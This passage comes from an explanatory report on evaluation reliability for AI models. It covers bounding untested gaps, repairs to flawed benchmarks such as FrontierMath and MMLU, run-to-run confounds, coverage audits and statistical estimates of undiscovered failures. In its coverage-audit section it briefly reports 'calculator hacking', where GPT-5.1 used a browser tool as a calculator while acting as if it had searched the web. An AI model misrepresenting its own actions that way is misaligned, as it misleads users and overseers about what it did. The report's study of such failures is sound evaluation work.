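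The limit applies only to failures that would turn up in the kind of use the team is sampling, so the sessions have to come from real use or from a source that differs from it in a known way. The customer-service team drew its prompts from the wrong pool, so the limit would have covered undiscovered failures in the main language but not in the second. The method also counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one.

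### Thin margins and linked prompts

The customer-service team's upper limit was 1.215%, well below the 2% limit. If it had been 1.9%, a gap covering more than 0.1% of use could have broken the 2% limit. The break-even rate for the second language would have been about 5%, and the probe would have needed 56 clean prompts.

A margin can also be less reliable than it looks, because the calculation of *p* usually accounts only for the random choice of prompts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, even though the problems were the same each time. A team with a two-point margin from a single run can't use the bound with much confidence.

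A failure rate also doesn't always carry over from the test to real use. When Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with what happened after release, most were within a factor of two to five. The worst was off by a factor of 21, with "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4 predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Rates this low are proportionally harder to predict than a failure rate near 1%. But the assistant's upper limit would reach 2% if it were too low by a factor of only 1.65, and testing the second language would not reveal an error in the other 97% of requests.

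The 26% limit assumes that the ten prompts are independent. If one employee writes them all from the same template, the assistant may well pass or fail them together. If the results always match, ten prompts provide no more information than one, and passing one prompt shows only that *r* is below 95%. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results, ten prompts provide about as much information as three, so *r* could be as high as 63%. The team should draw the prompts at random from real second-language requests, with no more than one from each customer.

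### Gaps that affect every item

Some gaps affect the whole test, so there is no separate untested share to measure. If the grader is too lenient everywhere, or the testers gave the model too little computing power, *w* is 100%. The team then learns nothing new from the break-even formula, because it already knew that the conclusion changes if the true failure rate is above the limit.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a gap of this kind. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent tasks to complete on a computer and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each one. Anthropic's engineers ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, ranging from strict enforcement of those amounts to no cap. The score was six percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

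The setting affected more than the 5.8% of tasks that ended in an infrastructure error under strict enforcement. Up to three times the recommended amounts, extra resources removed most of the errors but barely changed the score, since the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agents used the extra memory for approaches they couldn't otherwise have tried, such as installing large software packages. Counting only crashes would have missed more than half of that later gain.

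Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under three points unless the settings are documented and matched. For a gap like this, the team has to run at least a sample of the whole test under both settings, because it can't identify the affected items in advance.

### An unexplained swing

An engineer can also claim a bound without having one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers in person to check that they understand their own work. One of its examples, about an evaluation report for a model that is about to be released, illustrates this mistake. The example is fictional, generated by Claude Fable and edited by the researchers, so it isn't evidence of how often engineers reason this way.

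The auditors noticed that the team had run one set of benchmarks twice, and that the first run showed a six-point swing on a reasoning benchmark. The engineer had thought of three possible causes: a bug in the order the software loaded the data, competition for resources on a shared cluster, and ordinary variation between runs. The engineer reran the benchmarks with a new random seed on a reserved machine, got results in the usual range, and published those. Finding the cause would have taken about two days, and the report was due that week.

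The engineer argues that the cause doesn't matter because a loading bug would have affected only one section of the benchmark, and that section scored within a point of its usual value in the second run. When the auditor asks how this limits the impact and what justified leaving out the first run, the engineer has no answer.

The argument gives a value of *w* for only one of the three causes. A loading bug might be confined to one section, but competition for resources could affect any item, as it did on Terminal-Bench. If the swing was ordinary variation, the first run was as valid as the second, and the team should have pooled the two. Because the engineer changed the seed and the machine together, a normal second result doesn't show which explanation is right. Scores in the usual range don't rule out the bug, since it could have been there all along.

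Bodkin and colleagues call the impact analysis flawed but still pass the engineer, because their audit tests understanding and the engineer could see the problem once the auditor asked. An audit of the evaluation itself should be stricter. The engineer might still have been right to put off the two days of work if little depended on that benchmark. That would have been a judgement about whether the work was worth the time, and the report should have included both runs and said that nobody knew why they differed.

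## What happened when flawed tests were repaired

The bounds give the most that a flaw could have changed. Maintainers and outside researchers have repaired several well-known tests, or at least removed the bad items, which provides some evidence of how much flaws change results in practice. Scores nearly always changed, but rankings often stayed the same, depending mainly on whether the flaws had affected all the models alike.

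### FrontierMath

The largest recent repair was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model can use Python to work out its answer, which is typically a large whole number or a complicated expression. A program then checks the answer against the key.

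When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time version 2 came out on 12 June 2026, Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

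Before the review, Epoch had recorded errors as it came across them, and a count made that way is a poor guide to how many errors remain unfound. Anyone who had calculated the ranking bounds with a 10% flaw rate would have trusted leads that are not secure at a flaw rate of 42%.

Scores on the new version were higher across the board and the rankings were similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though the announcement gives no measure of how similar. Simple arithmetic shows why the two results might go together. Suppose no model can pass a share *f* of the problems, because the key is wrong or the question is garbled, and a model solves a share *a* of the sound ones. Then:

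score before repair = (1 − *f*) × *a*

If the model does equally well on the repaired problems, its new score is *a*. With *f* at 42%, a model that solves half the sound problems rises from 29% to 50%, and one that solves 80% of them rises from 46% to 80%. Their order stays the same, but the gap grows from 17 points to 30. Real repairs don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a faulty problem, and the repaired problems may be easier or harder than the rest.

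The repair also makes progress over time harder to judge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compared the 88% with a score below 10% for Opus 4.5 in early 2026, when only the faulty version existed. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems. Even if no model could have passed any of those 19, a 10% score on the old version would correspond to only about 16% on the other 31, so the repair probably explains little of the difference.

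### Claims about what models could not do

The FrontierMath errors did more damage to Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of how many of the problems current models could solve given many attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less. Across all the model runs Epoch had on file, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 70% and, with 10% set aside for errors, that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models.

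A model at the limit of its ability would produce that pattern, but so would a test full of wrong keys, because a model can match a wrong key only by luck, however many times it tries. If all the problems that Epoch later fixed or removed had been impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been about 58%, barely above the 57% that models had already reached. Epoch hasn't published how many were impossible, so some of that 20% may really have been too hard, but little evidence of that remains.

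The same post repeated a projection that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. That score may have been unreachable for any model on the faulty version, but Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in June. A developer that relies on a low score to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability has the same problem, because errors in the test may have kept the score low.

### Why rankings often survive

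All the models miss many of the same flawed questions, so fixing those questions raises all the scores together. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flag. After this review, flags remained on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed (61%), but on only 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%).

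Dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved 0.3 points ahead of it, and the ranking did not otherwise change. The new scores are provisional because no clinician had yet checked the flags. However, more than half the flagged questions could not have affected the ranking, because every model had got them wrong.

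In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering academic subjects from virology to law, using a method that could find only this harmless kind. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had already estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contained errors, and had found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled. Yue and Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 of the questions and picked out the 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave another. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong on 63 of these, including 29 where the error was previously unknown, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

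Correcting those keys would add about 1.1 points (61 out of 5,406) to the score of each of the twelve models but couldn't change their order, because the models all gave the same answers to those questions. The study's comparison also included 85 wrong keys that the earlier expert review had corrected. The models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. The other 51 include every key on which the models' answers differed, which are the errors that could change a ranking.

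Agreement among fewer models is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, and found 134 questions on which all usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. The paper treats these only as candidates for correction. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items to remove any shared tendency.

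### Rankings that changed

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had 88 flawed questions. Among the models compared in Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original version and second on the revised one. Leading models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so a few dozen bad questions can account for most of the difference between them.

A flawed grader can distort results as much as flawed questions can. Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems from mathematics olympiads and similar contests. Its original automated grader, Omni-Judge, is a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician check every problem twice. They edited 647 and set aside 247 that this kind of grader can't mark fairly, such as proofs. One problem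 asked for the perimeter of a figure that the dataset didn't include. GPT-5 answered that the figure was missing, and Omni-Judge marked that answer wrong.

The researchers then graded five models' answers to the 4,181 remaining problems twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the grader. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher, so its errors didn't affect all models equally. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of them, the dataset itself was wrong despite the cleaning. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal.

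The grader alone caused the change of order in that study. Ballon and colleagues didn't run the models on the original and edited problems side by side, so their results don't show how much the 647 edits mattered.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of flaw across twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Language models flagged questions that were available online, questions that a model could answer from the options alone by a shortcut, and questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for clear writing. Removing either of the first two groups left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Removing the badly written questions moved models by up to two places. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.927 with the old one (1 would be an identical order), compared with 0.986 after removing the same number of questions at random. GPT-5 lost first place to Gemini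 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth.

Those three were already within 1.3 points of one another, so the result mostly concerns models with close scores. The flags are also imperfect, since the language models agreed only moderately with human annotators about writing errors. The questions were also removed rather than repaired. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that the remaining questions may cover different topics or be easier, and that comparing against random removal of the same number doesn't control for this. They suggest repairing each item, keeping the original spread of topics, and testing all the models again.

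### The audits that nobody publishes

These cases don't show how often a repair changes a conclusion. Audits that find a sound test are less interesting to publish, as are corrections that move every score by a tenth of a point. Researchers also tend to audit tests they already suspect and to start with the suspicious items, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The medical study is a partial exception because its auditor also checked a random sample of 60 questions that every model had got right, and flagged none of them.

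Maintainers may also be biased in the other direction. Other people have built on the old results, so maintainers have some reason to stress that the rankings held. The cases are better evidence of which flaws are dangerous than of how common those flaws are.

### Repairs that add new flaws

Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and told them which writing errors to fix. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%. But 56–68% of the rewritten questions had an error that the original didn't.

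More elaborate revisions had similar problems. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra options that language models wrote to be wrong. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, as intended. But according to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but one of the new options is "does not change". Some of the drop in accuracy therefore came from marking models wrong for correct answers.

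Rewriting a flawed question can also fix its wording but change what it tests. In a small trial by Firoozi and colleagues, which Moore and Diana review, an automated system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the results free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

A team that repairs a test should therefore have someone check the new items without knowing which ones changed. The customer-service team's second-language prompts need the same care, because if a machine translates them badly, the assistant's failures will partly reflect the translation.

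### What else changes between two runs

A re-run may come months after the original run, when the team may be using different software, a different hosting company or different settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measured or collected the effects of several such changes when the model and test questions stayed the same.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
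| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| The interface for sending requests to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents | 23 points, by MiniMax's own report |
| Prompt wording and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions | 74% to 80%, within the range of chance |

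The hosting company made the largest difference. GLM-4.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as failures for this experiment. For its public leaderboard, Epoch normally repeats failed requests until they work, and an evaluator who did the same would see a smaller spread. One who overlooked a change of provider might wrongly attribute a 40-point drop to the repaired questions.

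*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such differences: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, given the model more computing power, or used a different subset of the problems. All three may have differed at once, so nobody outside can tell how much each contributed.

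Later in 2025, Epoch found that GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual token budget and 29% with ten times that budget. GPT-5 had exceeded the old budget on only 3% of the problems, so part of the rise was probably luck, or the model working differently when the prompt allowed it more tokens. Epoch adopted the larger budget in November but re-ran only a selection of recent, strong models. Those models' scores on versions 1 and 2 can be compared fairly cleanly because the published prompt and token limits are the same. For a model last tested in mid-2025, the comparison would mix the effect of the repaired problems with that of a tenfold larger budget.

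### How to make a clean comparison

Re-scoring avoids most of these difficulties because it reuses existing answers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) re-scored agents' patches using human maintainers instead of automated tests, as large a change of grader as any described here. The patches came from runs that Epoch had stored, so no new scaffold or provider could affect them.

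A smaller FrontierMath repair, in January 2026, is a good example of combining re-scoring with a partial re-run. Epoch AI had found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch graded the stored answers again, and five model configurations gained a point. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch re-ran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained from both corrections, which together raised its score by about four percentage points on a set of 48 private problems. Epoch adjusted the scores, changed the version number and described the changes publicly.

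The 10% cut-off saved money, but it left a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem with a score about two points too low. This hardly matters when comparing the top models, but a team using the whole ranking should re-run the corrected problem on every model.

When several things have to change, the team should change them one at a time. Suppose the customer-service team has corrected its grader and replaced 60 of its 2,000 prompts with second-language ones, and that the company moved the assistant to a new hosting provider after the original test. The team gets these results:

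| Prompts | Grader | System | Failures in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | As first tested | 16 |
| Original | Corrected | As first tested (stored answers) | 21 |
| Original | Corrected | On the new provider | 43 |
| With second language | Corrected | On the new provider | 46 |

Of the roughly 30 extra failures, 22 appeared when the provider changed, so the company should investigate that change first. The corrected grader accounts for five and the new prompts for about three. A team with only the first and last rows would see the failure rate rise from 0.8% to 2.3% after the second language was added and would probably blame the language, even though the assistant now fails on more than 2% of the original prompts too.

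Using the same prompts in the second and third rows also makes it easier to rule out chance. Let *b* be the number of prompts that went from pass to fail and *c* the number that went from fail to pass. The change in failures is *b* − *c*, and its standard error, the size of change that chance alone would typically produce, is roughly √(*b* + *c*). If 27 prompts got worse and 5 got better, failures rose by 22, nearly four times the standard error of 5.7. Treating the two totals as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 8, which makes the same change look less certain.

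If the company can still run the assistant on the old provider, the team should test the new prompts there too. That run would show whether the original conclusion was false when the team published it or became false when the provider changed. The team should publish all the rows, since customers who relied on the first result need to know which happened.

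## How coverage is audited

Epoch AI underestimated the errors in FrontierMath until it looked for them systematically, and the customer-service team learned only after the test that a language was missing. A team can't judge how much a gap matters until it finds the gap, so it needs ways to search for gaps deliberately. A coverage audit measures what share of the relevant failure modes, or of real use, a test suite exercises.

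### Mapping claims to tests

The easiest method needs no new data. The team lists every risk and use that its conclusion covers and writes down which tests check each one. Any item without a test is a gap. For the assistant, the list might include the topics on the help pages, the languages customers write in and the harms the company has promised to prevent, such as leaking a customer's address. If the second language had been on that list, the team would have found in an afternoon that no test covered it.

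In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) audited how well benchmarks cover the EU Code of Practice, which names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) relevant to large-scale risks. They used a language model to label which of these 22 categories each of 194,955 questions tested. The questions came from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

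| Category in the Code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
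| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Topics with only a few questions are nearly as worrying as topics with none. A model that got all 17 weapons questions wrong might still answer up to 16% of such questions correctly, by the same calculation used for a clean probe.

The large counts are less reassuring than they look. Most of the "hallucination" questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which count only because a wrong answer to a factual question could be called a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700 MMLU questions, although the test has about 14,000. The rest are presumably practice questions distributed with the test.

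The zeros describe six benchmarks, not everything developers test. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, confidential tests by outside specialists, and SecureBio, which their own survey lists among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Measured coverage depends on which benchmarks are included. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates coverage of multi-agent risks as high, while Prandi and colleagues found no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems. A developer therefore has to map the coverage of its own tests, including the private ones.

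A coverage map also can't show a gap in something that nobody listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risk being tested and whether they understood it. It placed 170 of them under known and understood risks. This is a reason to start from somebody else's list, such as the EU's, because people who forgot to test a second language would probably have forgotten to list it too.

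### Combinations of features

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together, so a coverage map that tracks each feature separately will miss them. Suppose the team has added second-language prompts and now has four groups of test prompts.

| Group | Topic | Language | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivery | Main | Several messages |
| B | Refund | Main | One message |
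| C | Refund | Main | Several messages |
| D | Delivery | Second | One message |

Every topic, language and length appears at least once, so the map has no empty rows. But three features with two values each make 12 possible pairs of values, and the table contains only 10 of them. No prompt asks for a refund in the second language, and no second-language conversation has more than one message. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a set contains, here 10 out of 12, or 0.83. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman explain the measure with a similarly structured example about four animals.

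Software testers usually cover only pairs or triples of feature values because the number of complete combinations grows so fast. Ten features with four values each have over a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen prompts can include every pair.

Some evidence suggests that missing feature pairs matter for learned models. Lanus and Freeman describe an image classifier that was trained to recognise planes in pictures of Southern California and did worse on pictures of Northern California. A classifier trained on the northern pictures did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern pictures contained more of the southern pictures' feature pairs than the southern pictures contained of the northern ones'.

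In ordinary software, a faulty combination usually fails every time, so one test is enough to expose it. A machine learning model learns from repetition, so a combination that appears only once in the training data may have no effect on it, according to Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study in NIST's publication records. An auditor should therefore count how often each combination occurs, rather than only check whether it occurs. These counts are hard to interpret because, in the study's experiments with simple classifiers, uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

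That study is about training data, but frequency also matters in a test set. If the assistant fails on 20% of second-language refund requests, a test with only one such prompt will miss the problem 80% of the time. The team needs 14 of these prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The measure also depends on which features the team records. If nobody records whether a customer is angry, no combination involving anger will count as missing. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which features matter by retraining the model without each combination in turn and seeing where its performance falls. This is feasible for a small image classifier but far too expensive for a large language model, so the list of features for a language model remains a matter of judgement.

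### Comparing the suite with real use

Usage logs can replace some of the judgement in a coverage audit with a count. The team draws a random sample of real requests, sorts them by kind and counts those that belong to kinds no test covers. If 30 of 1,000 sampled requests are in an untested language, the untested share is about 3%, with a 95% range of 2.1% to 4.3%. The upper end is the safer figure for bounding how much the gap could matter.

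Complaints and incident reports provide a second comparison. The team looks for a test that should have caught each reported failure. If there isn't one, the suite has a gap, however rare the failure was. Incidents are a biased sample because people report what they notice. The team can therefore use them to find gaps, but not to measure those gaps reliably.

If a test set contains too few requests of some kind, the team can give those requests more weight. Li and colleagues do this in their method for limiting the chance of undiscovered failures. If second-language prompts made up 0.3% of the tests and 3% of real use, each would count ten times. The correction works only if the team knows both shares, and it can't help when the test set has no such prompts.

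OpenAI's researchers avoided much of the problem by using real conversations as the test set, so nobody has to list the uses in advance. Williams and colleagues argue that this mostly reduces coverage to simulating enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them. After each release, the researchers audit real traffic for any important kind of misbehaviour missing from their list of misbehaviours.

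The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied. In this behaviour, called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

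The logs have gaps as well. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Logs also record only what people asked the previous system. If customers found the assistant useless in their own language and gave up, second-language requests could make up 3% of the logs but a much larger share of what customers want.

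Outside auditors rarely have logs. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, at least for ordinary chat.

### Reading individual results

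The methods above mainly find missing tests. Finding defective ones requires looking at individual questions and answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishers of benchmark results should release them question by question, because an average score can hide many faults. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

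Auditors can't read millions of responses, so they need a way to decide where to look. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. If a single average score summarises a model's ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each question. When weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the question may be flawed. The researchers measured how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others, and sent the most suspicious questions to experts.

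The experts reviewed the top 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the best-performing benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) turned out to have real flaws, and the other eight had lower rates. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier careful revision had missed. The flaws were of very different kinds:

- A GSM8K grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".
- In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had turned a seven into a three, which left the question with no correct option.
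- A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a demeaning story about her. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

Grading faults are the hardest to find by reading the questions, because the question and the key may both be fine. The researchers therefore also gave OpenAI's o1 model sample answers along with each question and key. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, human reviewers found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader, and 98% of the questions o1 flagged were faulty.

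The 84% is the method's precision, the share of flagged questions that are really faulty. It doesn't measure the share of all faulty questions that the method found. Truong and colleagues report that none of their statistical signals caught every known fault in GSM8K and that different signals caught different faults. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since similar models make similar mistakes. A question that every model gets wrong has no pattern to analyse, so the method could miss wrong answer keys of the kind that unanimous disagreement exposed in MMLU.

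The customer-service team has only one assistant, so it can't use response patterns and has to read transcripts. It should read a large sample of passes as well as the failures. If the team reads 100 randomly chosen passes and agrees with the grader every time, up to 3% of all the passes could still be wrong. That would add about 59 failures to the 16 it counted and put the failure rate far above the 2% limit. To keep the upper limit on the failure rate below 2%, the team would need to read nearly 400 passes without finding a mistake.

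### Estimating what nobody has found

Some failure modes will still be unknown after this work. Statisticians have several ways to use the known failures to estimate how many unknown ones remain, or how often they will occur.

The Good–Turing estimate also works on a sample of failures alone. Suppose the team later collects 500 failures at random from live use, sorts them into modes, and finds six modes that appear exactly once. The estimate is that about 1.2% of future failures (6 in 500) will be of a new mode. If the assistant fails on 0.8% of requests, about one request in 10,000 will fail in a new mode. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

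The 1.2% is less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error that holds for any distribution of failures. With *N* independent observations and a 5% chance of being wrong, the limit is:

1/*N* + 2.42 × √( ln(80) / *N* )

For 500 failures this comes to 23 percentage points, so the team can strictly guarantee only that fewer than about a quarter of future failures will be new. The real error is usually much smaller. Another sample of 500 might easily have contained three one-off modes, for an estimate of 0.6%, or ten, for an estimate of 2%. But guaranteeing an error below two points would take about 64,000 failures.

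The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures. If it files "gave the wrong refund deadline" and "misstated the last day for refunds" as separate modes, it may count two one-off modes instead of one that occurred twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) left such paraphrases unmerged and therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. A team that filed everything under "wrong answer" would get an estimate of zero. The team should choose its sorting rule before it starts counting and base the rule on a practical question, such as whether one repair would prevent both failures.

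Capture–recapture uses two teams. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that two teams test the assistant separately. The first finds 30 failure modes, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the modes that exist, its 24 imply a total of 40:

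estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the teams found 36 different modes (30 + 24 − 18), so they missed an estimated four. With numbers this small, the standard error is about three, so the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about nine missed modes.

The calculation assumes that the teams find failure modes independently and that all modes are about equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has another 20 failure modes that appear only in the second language, which nobody on either team reads. The teams would still find 30 and 24 modes, with 18 in common, and the estimate would still be 40 when there were actually 60. If the teams had divided the topics between them, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

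Using different kinds of testers reduces the problem. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could rediscover known security flaws in software. Spreading the same number of attempts across different models found more of the flaws, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. Since they still shared some blind spots, an estimate based on two models could be too low.

Seeding faults removes the need for a second team. Someone plants defects in a copy of the assistant, such as a wrong returns period for one product, and doesn't tell the testers. If the testers catch 15 of 20, their catch rate is 75%. If the same testers had found the 36 real modes at that rate, the total would be 48, with 12 still unknown. Twenty defects give only a rough rate, between 53% and 89%, so the total could be from about 41 to 68. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes both this method and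 the two-team version for software security, and notes that such estimates lose value when developers change the code quickly. The same is true if the company updates its assistant every week.

Planted defects also have to resemble real ones in difficulty and number. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one language model found 91% of the security flaws in C programs with one flaw per file, but only 39% in programs with nine per file. A team that plants defects one at a time could therefore greatly overestimate how well it finds them in a system that has many. Planted defects are also limited to the kinds the team has thought of.

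If capture–recapture gives an estimate of four missed failure modes and seeding gives 12, evaluators shouldn't average them. Blind spots shared by the two teams lower the capture–recapture estimate, so the disagreement is a reason to suspect such blind spots and bring in testers with different backgrounds. The methods could also agree and both be wrong, because a category of failure that neither team considered, nobody planted and the grader can't recognise would not affect either estimate. An automatic grader adds to the risk because failures it overlooks never enter the sample. Li and colleagues therefore require that every true failure have some chance of a careful check, even if the grader has passed it.

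### From small tests to large deployments

A team may know about a failure but never see it in testing because it is too rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely such a failure is to appear when many more people use the system. A model's answers can vary, so a request that gets a safe reply on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the hundredth. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful reply to each test request and focused on the riskiest ones.

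The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests. If *p* is the probability that the riskiest of *n* requests produces the failure, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test requests and extend it to larger *n*.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the assistant reveal a customer's address, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a quarter, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 has about a 1 in 180 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has about a 1 in 50 chance. The team would have good reason to expect a leak after release even if it had never seen one.

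The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all the misuse settings in their main comparison. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the failure, the failure is over 99% likely to happen at least once.

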